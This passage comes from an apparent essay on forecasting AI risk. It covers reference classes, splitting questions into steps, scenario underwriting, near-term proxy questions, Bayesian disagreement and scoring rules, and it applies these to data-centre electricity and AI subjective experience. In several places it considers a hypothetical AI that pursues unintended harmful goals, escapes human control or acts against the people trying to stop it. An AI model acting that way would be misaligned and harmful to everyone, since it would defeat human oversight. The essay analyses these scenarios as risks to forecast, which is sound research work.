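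To estimate the chance of an accident that kills everyone from smaller mass-casualty accidents, we have to assume how quickly frequency falls as the death toll rises. Suppose an accident kills at least 10,000 people once every 30 years (an invented rate). An accident that killed all eight billion people would be 800,000 times as large. If frequency is inversely proportional to size, we should expect one every 24 million years, or a chance of 1 in 240,000 per century. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of size, the chance is about 1 in 270 per century. We can't determine from records of accidents that killed thousands which relationship holds at eight billion, or whether either does. Those records also include no accident whose cause could plan against the people trying to stop it.

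Estimates from the three classes range from less than 1 in 200,000 to more than one half. Narayanan and Kapoor go a little far in saying that the classes provide no information about the main uncertainties, since the fate of the mammoths illustrates one way of losing control to a more capable species. They do accept that past catastrophes and technical breakthroughs can offer qualitative insight. But the classes are a very poor basis for numerical estimates, and extinction from AI shows this sign of deep uncertainty about as strongly as any question could.

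### When theory can replace past cases

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of that risk. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, indicate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. Checking only for past catastrophes would wrongly class asteroid risk as deeply uncertain.

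Extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones resembles the extrapolation for accidents, but the same physics governs both sizes of asteroid. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern it, and no equations describe them reliably. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a general AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far less reliable than those about asteroids, and note that the result would not show whether people would lose control anyway. A reader of their essay added that the asteroid risk without precautions is well defined, because an asteroid's path does not depend on what we do. AI companies, the reader noted, try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product, so it is hard to say what "without precautions" would mean.

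The remaining option is personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who rely on it still need past cases or a theory, and are only excused from explaining which of them supports the number. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The written reasons for such forecasts included speculation about how AI might behave but hardly any quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers are guesses, and they doubt that we can tell whose guesses to trust by looking at who has a good record on other questions.

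They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they say better evidence could change their conclusion. So their argument is about how well supported today's numbers are. It would be weaker if someone found a broader class of past cases that fitted the question, or if parts of the question had comparable past cases of their own.

### Tetlock's reply

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, holds that nothing is completely unique. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a summary from the forecasting company he co-founded, recommends searching creatively for comparison classes even when an event looks unprecedented. In 2015, Greece seemed about to leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Tetlock suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an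 international agreement or a forced currency conversion, all of which have happened many times.

There is evidence that using comparison classes helps forecasters. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) analyses the reasons people gave for their forecasts in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Asked in 2019 whether North Korea would test a medium-range or longer missile that summer, one forecaster wrote about the leader's craving for attention, while another noted that the last known launch was in 2017. The researchers trained a program to recognise the second kind of reasoning and found that the more accurate forecasters used it more often. This doesn't prove that comparison classes made them accurate, since good forecasters may differ in other ways too. The researchers also warn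 that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes produce a better forecast than a crude comparison class.

Their questions were very different from whether AI will cause human extinction. They lasted from several weeks to about a year, and only 15 of the 399 in one 2019 tournament concerned technology, including one about a deal between two Italian telecoms companies. Missile launches and failed negotiations also recur under fairly similar conditions, so a forecaster who picks a slightly wrong set of past cases may still get a useful estimate.

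Tetlock and the two sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, agree that the lack of a comparison class is a matter of degree. They disagree about how broad a class can be and still be useful. Tetlock's own advice includes a limit, since the first commandment in Good Judgment's summary is to avoid "cloud-like" questions, on which even sophisticated statistics do no better than chance. Searching for comparison classes is good advice, but the search may not succeed.

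### Splitting a question into steps

Tetlock's second commandment is to break a problem into knowable and unknowable parts, as the physicist Enrico Fermi did. The blog Slate Star Codex gives the example of forecasting whether a war between North and South Korea will kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. Poor forecasters rely on a general impression, such as that North Korea is "crazy", while superforecasters divide the question into parts and look for how often relevant events have happened before. *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* reports that estimates built this way from crude assumptions often score remarkably well in forecasting tournaments.

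Splitting an event into steps works best when there are past cases of every step. An engineer can use the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate the chance of a meltdown in a type of reactor that has never run. The engineer also needs to know how the failures are linked, because one flood could disable several pumps at once.

A forecast of AI extinction can also be split into steps. The ranges in the table are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have happened.

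| Step, this century | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that surpasses people at nearly everything | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Some such AI pursues harmful goals that nobody intended | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| People fail to stop it and everyone dies | 0.1% | 30% | 300 |
| All three | 0.012% | 16% | 1,350 |

Trends in AI capabilities give evidence about the first step, and experiments with existing systems give evidence about the second. Even if research established probabilities of 75% and 40% for those steps, the answer would still range from 0.03% to 9%, a factor of 300. Splitting the question helps show which step we know least about, but that last step has no more precedents than the original question.

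In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptical and concerned groups agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe remained far apart.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also introduce errors. Three steps that each have a 50% chance give 12.5% if they are independent. If the first step makes each of the others 90% likely, the answer is 40.5%, so a forecaster who treats the steps as independent would be too low by a factor of about three. A list of steps also describes only one route to an outcome, and the forecaster has to add the chance of every other route. Someone who keeps dividing a single route into more steps, and lowers the probability a little at each one, can make almost anything look unlikely.

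Splitting the research into steps also adds little when nobody knows how many steps remain. Davidson tested versions of the 2021 model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. These versions gave much lower chances of success in the first years of research, but after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because the forecaster couldn't rule out that only one step was left.

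### Scenarios and underwriters

A forecaster can only split a question into steps that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that this is the deeper problem with catastrophic risks from AI, many of which nobody has yet imagined. They also warn against assuming that the worst disaster on record is the worst possible. They propose writing the missing cases as fiction and having insurance specialists put figures on them.

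In each round, one team writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimates how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. An agency combines these figures with estimates for past disasters, publishes the result and commissions another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues keep the two roles apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a lurid story and give it a very low probability.

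One model for estimating losses without comparable past cases is an American government programme on terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large quantity of radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with a light wind from the south-west. Nothing like this had ever happened, but insurers could estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical bills because they knew what they insured in the area and what such things cost.

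The Atlanta exercise dealt mainly with losses, but a forecast also needs a frequency. Suppose underwriters estimate that an AI-assisted attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion. The expected loss is $2 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $20,000. Underwriters can check the $20 billion against past building costs and hospital bills, but they have nothing comparable for checking the 1 in 10,000.

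The mathematics in *Dark Speculation* doesn't remove this difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters underestimates the expected yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ, where λ is the yearly frequency of such disasters, ξ is their average cost, and π is the chance that the analyst would have noticed the risk anyway. But λ and ξ are the underwriters' own estimates, so the formula measures how far the analyst's figure is from the underwriters' figure, not how far it is from the true loss. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses have no "reality check", and they treat the errors in them as averaging out to zero, but underwriters who had all read the same alarming story might well err in the same direction. They also consider over-anxious underwriters, but without real events nobody could tell whether the underwriters actually hired were anxious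 or sensible.

The proposal is most useful for disasters on the scale of a city or an industry, which cause familiar kinds of damage. It could give planners a longer list of possible outcomes, rough costs for each, and points at which someone could intervene. On the five-level scale of uncertainty, it could move a question from level 5, where analysts cannot list the possible futures, to level 4, where they can list them but not rank them. The list would still miss some futures. Carpenter and colleagues note that writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories, and that a hostile AI might choose the actions nobody had described. For extinction, planners could not base even the cost estimates on insurance records, because there are no past claims.

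## No near-term event that would test the rival views

An estimate of a catastrophe that nobody has seen can still deserve some trust if it implies a near-term proxy, meaning an event in the next few years that other people can check for. Researchers have found events that would shift the views of most people on one side of some disputes about AI, but the best candidates so far for the dispute over extinction would be expected to shift views only a little.

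### What a test needs

A useful proxy resolves soon enough to affect the decision at hand, has an uncertain outcome, and is more likely under one rival view than another.

Suppose one theory holds that AI progress will speed up sharply once AI does most of the research, and another holds that a shortage of chips will prevent this. We will soon know whether chip prices rise next year, but both theories might put the chance at 70%, in which case neither result would favour one theory over the other. A better test is whether the first company to automate most of its research doubles its rate of progress within a year. If the first theory gives this an 80% chance and the second gives it 20%, a doubling would favour the first theory by a likelihood ratio of 4, and no doubling would favour the second by the same ratio. But if no company will automate most of its research before 2040, this test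 won't be available in the near term.

### Why shared evidence can leave a gap

Two people may still disagree after a good test. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, about 250 times lower. These probabilities are close to the medians at the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration. By Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio of what they observe. If they agree on that ratio, both odds change by the same factor and remain about 250 times apart.

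| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Person who began at 20% | Person who began at 0.1% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.01% | 2 |
| 1 (no information) | 20% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 10 | 71% | 1% | 70 |
| 250 | 98% | 20% | 78 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 91% | 9 |

The sceptic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach 20%, and the same evidence would make the other person almost certain. Moderately alarming evidence therefore widens the gap between them in percentage points, and reassuring evidence narrows it, even though they agree completely about how strong the evidence is.

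The last row shows that the gap in odds need not matter forever, because enough evidence brings both people close to certainty, and they would then probably support the same policies. The evidence can come in small pieces, since eight independent observations with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 256. The observations must be independent because eight signs of the same technical advance may provide little more evidence than one.

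People who agree on how strongly a piece of evidence supports each view should at least update their forecasts in the same direction when they see it. Neither side updated much in the 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, which suggests that participants had heard most of the arguments before or gave them likelihood ratios close to 1.

### The value of a test question

The value of a proxy question is the amount of uncertainty that its answer can be expected to remove. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome by its entropy. For an outcome with probability *p*, this is

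*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at 50%. Suppose a test event has probability *c*, and someone's estimate of the distant outcome would become *p*₁ if the event happened and *p*₀ if it did not. The share of the uncertainty that the test should remove is

value = [*H*(*p*) − *cH*(*p*₁) − (1 − *c*)*H*(*p*₀)] ÷ *H*(*p*)

A question that would settle the matter scores 100%, and a question whose answer would change nothing scores zero.

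One forecaster in the study put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and the chance of a certain kind of AI incident by 2030 at 0.5%. If the incident happened, the forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. The question of whether it will happen scores 25%, which is extraordinarily high for this subject. But the forecaster was 99.5% sure that it would not happen, and its absence would lower the estimate only to 0.05%. An event with an even chance of happening that would move the same forecaster's estimate to either 0.15% or 0.05% scores less than 2%. The measure can therefore favour a very unlikely event that would greatly change the forecast over one whose outcome is in doubt. An analyst should report *c* alongside the score.

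McCaslin and colleagues also define a "value of discrimination", which is how much a question should narrow the gap between two particular people. It can be negative, because a question can be very informative to both people and still leave them further apart, as with the ratio of 10 in the table.

### Questions drawn from 24 interviews

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether careful interviews could produce better proxies. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The same eight then spent longer on a shortlist and, for comparison, rated ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

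| Test event | Deadline | Origin | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the world's response has not reduced the risk | 2050 | Interviews | 6.3% |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, the vote, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
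| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | Interviews | 1.4% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 2030 | Website | 0.27% |
| AI matches people on a set of graduate-level exams | 2040 | Website | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. The popular questions are a weak comparison, though, because people choose them for being interesting in themselves, not for what they imply about extinction.

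The ranking within the list is much less reliable. The 3.6% in the second row depends mainly on one forecaster's score of 25%, without which the average would be about 0.5%. No two questions on the shortlist had a statistically significant difference, and all eight raters were sceptics who had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration.

Eleven experts who were more worried about AI also rated questions from the shortlist. Their best question for 2030 scored 1.3%, while their best for 2070 scored 14.7%. The 2070 question was whether there would still be no very capable AI system that also tested as safe. By these ratings, the experts expected to learn a good deal about the danger eventually, but little of it by 2030.

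People may underestimate how much their own opinions will change. In early 2024, seven of the eight superforecasters estimated the risk again for a follow-up survey. Two had raised their estimates about fourfold since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that intervening events or thinking through scenarios may have caused the increases. The list of questions evidently did not include everything that could change the forecasters' minds.

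### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
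|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Together, the four results favour the experts' view of AI progress. Their combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 if they were independent, but the true figure is much lower because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The disagreement over the speed of progress therefore did have near-term proxies that provided evidence about which view was right.

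They did much less to settle the disagreement over extinction. A person can expect very capable AI and still think people will keep it under control, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did. Faster progress would affect when that person expects the danger to arise more than how large they think it is.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-run risk. Short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of each risk by 2100, so these data couldn't help settle the argument. But the check was weak. Thirty-eight questions can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Many questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that changed slowly, and on these a rule that predicted no change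 did as well as the typical participant. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### A test that closes one gap and leaves another

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters responded to hypothetical test results. The survey separates two disputes that people often treat as one: whether AI that does AI research would greatly speed up progress, and whether such a speed-up would transform or endanger society.

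The question on speed was about "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. It is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match a newer model if they had kept using older methods. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

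The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then imagined that by 2027 AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. On that assumption, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The gap fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5, or by about 85% in log-odds, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose.

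A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people about a day, made little difference to either group. Many participants already expected AI to exceed human performance on it by 2027. The RE-Bench question resolves soon but fails the second condition, because its outcome was hardly in doubt.

No result brought the two groups' forecasts of social consequences together. Participants considered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year. For each, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. When asked to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, so a large gap remained. As in the Bayes example, the groups roughly agreed on what a speed-up would imply, but they had started too far apart for it to produce agreement.

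These medians could easily change in a larger survey, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The question's value also depends on how likely the result is and on what people would conclude from its absence, which a conditional forecast doesn't measure. If a superforecaster thinks the month-long result is very unlikely by 2027, the test is worth less than the narrowed gap suggests. METR also found signs that participants had understood the definition of acceleration differently, so people might still dispute whether acceleration had occurred.

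### How proxies wear out

A proxy stops being useful once everyone expects the same result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes this happening to the MMLU benchmark. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with about 90% for human experts. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many leading models later scored in the high 80s. Another score of 88% would now be unsurprising on almost any view of AI's future.

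RAND's review also warns that scores can rise because developers trained a model on text that contains the test questions, or concentrated on the particular skills the test measures. In one experiment, researchers hid an answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have been trained on the test. Someone who expects slow progress can attribute a high score to test questions in the training data, while someone who expects fast progress accepts it as a sign of real ability. They then assign different likelihood ratios to the same score, so publishing it may not bring their views closer.

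Measures without a maximum score last longer, but forecasters can still set their questions too low. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used such a measure, from METR, to ask its panel how long a software task AI could complete reliably by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the Mythos preview's result was already within the range of the groups' median forecasts, which removed much of the uncertainty about the year-end answer.

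The experts and superforecasters had given nearly the same forecast for 2026, so the outcome could not have helped much in judging which group was right. The groups disagreed more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Forecasters also have to connect task length to the question people care about. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used task length to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In 2026 the group added two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers. Its forecasters explained that nobody knew which task length would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite length would. They also disagreed about how fast the trend would accelerate, and small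 differences in those estimates produced very different dates.

The speed-up has a clearer threshold but is harder to measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the milestone would need a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. A METR study had estimated a speed-up as low as 1.04, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated about 4. Starting from those figures instead, with everything else unchanged, gives 44 months and 13 months. The new input replaced uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the current speed-up, which researchers can at least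 reduce by measuring.

### Whether a track record can replace a test

When no event can test a forecast, people often look at the forecaster's record instead. RAND's review notes that no such record exists for artificial general intelligence, since nobody can score forecasts of its arrival until it arrives. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue on mathematical grounds that even a very long record would not expose a forecaster who overestimates rare events.

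They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for an event whose true chance is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different sets of events. Each earns a logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

G's habit matters for only 1 question in 100. On those questions F's average advantage is about 0.0025, so over all questions it is about 0.000025. Luck makes each score vary by about 0.3, more than ten thousand times as much. Averaging reduces the effect of luck only in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, so we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts before we can expect F to come out reliably ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, we would need about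 a trillion.

These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. If F and G answer the same questions, luck on ordinary events affects both equally and cancels out. If the organiser also chooses only rare events, F and G differ on nearly every question.

| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, all probabilities equally common | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
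| Same for both, all probabilities equally common | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| Same for both, all true probabilities below 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

Extreme forecasts can be checked more simply. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there is only a 5% chance that none will happen, so seeing none happen would be good evidence that 1% was too high. A tournament could therefore detect the overestimation of rare events if the organisers set out to, although telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take tens of thousands of questions.

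The objection is stronger for extinction, mainly because comparable cases are lacking and less because of the scoring arithmetic. Organisers would need hundreds of comparable rare events with known outcomes, and extinction is hard to estimate because there are no such cases to draw on. A forecaster who has correctly given tiny probabilities to hundreds of coups and bank failures has shown that they can handle small probabilities, but not that they know what advanced AI would do.

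Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimating a small risk more heavily than overestimating it. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% for something nearly impossible loses almost nothing. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10% or 0.001% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. But a reader who sees only "5%" would not guess that the forecaster thought the danger might well be negligible.

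### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasters when the outcome won't be known in time to score them against it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with good forecasting records into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

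Researchers tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how much 13 American policies would reduce deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could observe these effects directly, because that would require comparing deaths with and without each policy, and only one of the two could happen.

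The method can also reward a lazy consensus. Karger and colleagues describe three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Careful work becomes the only stable choice if the others know that at least one person will always do it and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer.

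The second belief is plausible for next month's infections but doubtful for extinction from AI, since people who have studied that question for years still disagree by factors of hundreds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, has now published its medians. Future participants could start from those numbers, and their forecasts would converge without any new evidence. The reward does not force agreement, since it did not remove the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022. But if later forecasts do converge, an analyst will have to find out whether forecasters were predicting events or each other's answers.

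Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how well they predict other people's opinions, which can be checked soon. This can encourage effort and honesty, but those opinions are only as informative as the evidence behind them, so the method does not provide a near-term test of the rival views.

### No test, or no test yet

There may be no good test question only because nobody has looked hard enough. McCaslin and colleagues found much better questions than the popular ones by interviewing people for an hour each, and their search was far from complete. They picked one question, on whether AI would buy more than $1 million of goods a year on its own, at random from those that had rated poorly in the first round. The worried experts later ranked it second among the questions for 2030. In METR's survey, a month-long project was informative where a day-long one was not. Both cases suggest that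 better design can produce better proxies.

Other tests are possible in principle, but outsiders can't see the results. According to RAND's review, the most direct evidence on whether progress will accelerate is the share of AI research done by AI. The best data are companies' internal records of productivity and code changes, which they keep private. If companies agreed to share those records, outsiders would have a proxy for testing the rival views, even without any advance in forecasting.

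Some disputes may have no early test because the rival views predict the same events before the outcome. One view in RAND's review is that AI will speed up research gradually, with visible effects at each stage. Another is that the decisive acceleration could happen inside a laboratory before much reaches the market. Visible effects over the next few years would favour the gradual view only slightly, since the second view allows them too. Their absence would not refute the second view, which doesn't predict early signs. A critic may reasonably object to a theory that fits every near-term result, but that doesn't show the theory is false.

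An analyst can begin to tell these cases apart by asking people on each side to write down, before any result is known, how likely various events are if their own view is right and if the other is. The people at 20% and 0.1% are 2.4 units apart in base-10 log-odds. If the most informative events they can find before 2030 have a combined likelihood ratio of 3, even a clear result would shift an estimate by only about half a unit, so this sign of deep uncertainty is present for that period. Failing to find a stronger test in an afternoon's search is very weak evidence that none exists. The adversarial collaboration provides better evidence that the dispute over extinction has no strong test this decade. It considered roughly 250 proposed questions, and the best was expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, though participants rated only 33 of them.

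Writing the ratios down in advance also guards against the opposite mistake of relying on a test that settles nothing. If AI exceeded people in 80% of fields, one camp could call this nearly complete success while the other said the remaining 20% was the hard part. Unless they had committed to ratios beforehand, both could claim to have expected the result.

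## Four AI questions put through the five signs

This section applies the five signs to four questions about AI: (a) how much electricity the world's data centres will use in 2030, (b) how fast the American economy will grow around 2050 if AI progress is rapid, (c) whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and (d) whether an AI system has subjective experience. The electricity question shows almost none of the signs and the subjective experience question shows most of them, so they are useful reference points for judging the other two.

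### Electricity use in 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, has changed its answer very little since 2025. The table gives three of its projections in terawatt-hours (1 TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours) and the yearly growth each requires.

| Published | Projection for 2030 | Starting point | Growth required |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 945 TWh | 415 TWh in 2024 | 14.7% a year |
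| April 2026 | 950 TWh | 485 TWh in 2025 | 14.4% a year |
| November 2026 | About 1,000 TWh | 485 TWh in 2025 | 15.6% a year |

The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported the first projection, and the second comes from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports the third, which is about 6% above the first. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), the newest figure belongs to the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on assumptions about what governments will do.

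Extrapolating from past growth gives a similar answer. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts growth at 12% a year over the five years to 2024, and in 2025 it was 17%. At those rates, 485 TWh would grow to 855 or 1,063 TWh in 2030. The higher figure is only about a quarter above the lower one, and all three projections fall between them.

Another forecast is harder to compare with the IEA's because it covers only AI, and only in the United States. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* expected AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030, and superforecasters expected less. The United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh a year, so 7% is about 300 TWh. That would be nearly a third of the IEA's total for all the world's data centres, which is plausible given how much of the industry is American. This is a loose check, but it shows no sign of a serious conflict between the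 two forecasts.

The agreement is a little surprising, because the trends behind electricity demand are extreme. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, while newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Suppose energy per task falls tenfold in a year. If the number of tasks of fixed difficulty grows elevenfold, electricity use rises by 10%, but if it grows ninefold, electricity use falls by 10%. After five years at these rates, electricity use on the first path is 2.7 times as high as on the second, so a model built only on these trends would be nearly useless.

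Physical limits on how fast companies can build data centres narrow the range. Data centres need grid connections, advanced chips and a type of memory that the IEA expects to be scarce until at least the end of 2027. The IEA says these shortages make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that growth could be faster after 2030, once investment has eased them. The same question about 2035 would therefore be harder. Technology companies can no longer pay for all the construction themselves, so it also depends on investors, who could lose confidence.

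Wording has caused some harmless confusion here. The Star wrote that data centres would use about 3% of the world's *energy* by 2030, but the IEA's figure is 3% of its *electricity*. The projected 950 TWh is less than 1% of all energy. Anyone can find this mistake by converting the units, and correcting it doesn't require anyone to change their view of AI.

### Subjective experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a first-person viewpoint on the world, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The AI researchers had published at leading AI venues. Their invitations did not reveal the topic, but only 6% of those invited took part.

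Each respondent saw one of two formats, and estimated either the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given year or the year by which that probability would reach a given level.

| Question | Median AI researcher | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
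| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found that the date at which the chance reached 50% did not differ significantly between the formats. That is a better result than in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, where a similar change of format halved the predicted wait for machines that outperform people. But when answers are this scattered, even a fairly large shift can fail to be statistically significant.

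The second format also gave respondents no way to answer "never". When the survey asked about "never" separately, the median member of the public gave it a 25% chance, which leaves at most 75% for all dates together. Yet the public's median date for a 90% chance was 2075. The two answers can't both be right, and the missing option probably made the dates earlier, as Dreksler and colleagues suspect. The researchers' medians are consistent, since their median chance for "never" was 10%.

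The spread of answers is more striking than the medians. For 2100, the researchers' probabilities had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Picking numbers between 0 and 100 at random would give a standard deviation of about 29. The researchers' spread was larger because many of their answers were near 0 or 100.

### Five signs without an agreed test

Nobody has a test for subjective experience in machines that most specialists accept, and this affects every sign.

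Both agreement and disagreement among the researchers are hard to interpret. No result has shown a forecaster to be wrong about a machine's experience, so if all 582 researchers had said 1%, we would have learned about their outlook but little about machines. They also specialise in AI, and may understand the term differently from philosophers and neuroscientists who study consciousness.

Theories of consciousness serve as the formal models here, and they contradict each other. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of causes and effects inside a system. On that view, a program on an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, however intelligent its behaviour. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to the way a system shares information among its parts, so the same program could be conscious if it were organised in the right way. A fair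 comparison would discard the theory that fits the record worse, but there is no record of which machines have been conscious. Researchers have proposed checklists of technical indicators, but these draw on the same theories, so the disagreement applies to them too.

An answer that stays the same when the question is reworded normally suggests that people have a settled probability, but here it may only show that they share a habit of thought. Dreksler and colleagues warn that respondents might have been more sceptical if the questions had stressed pleasure and pain, and there is no correct figure to check either version against.

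We don't know how many past cases there are of AI systems having subjective experiences, because any existing system might have them, whereas we know that AI has caused no extinctions so far. People can report their experiences, but a language model trained on such reports could produce similar ones whether or not it had any experiences.

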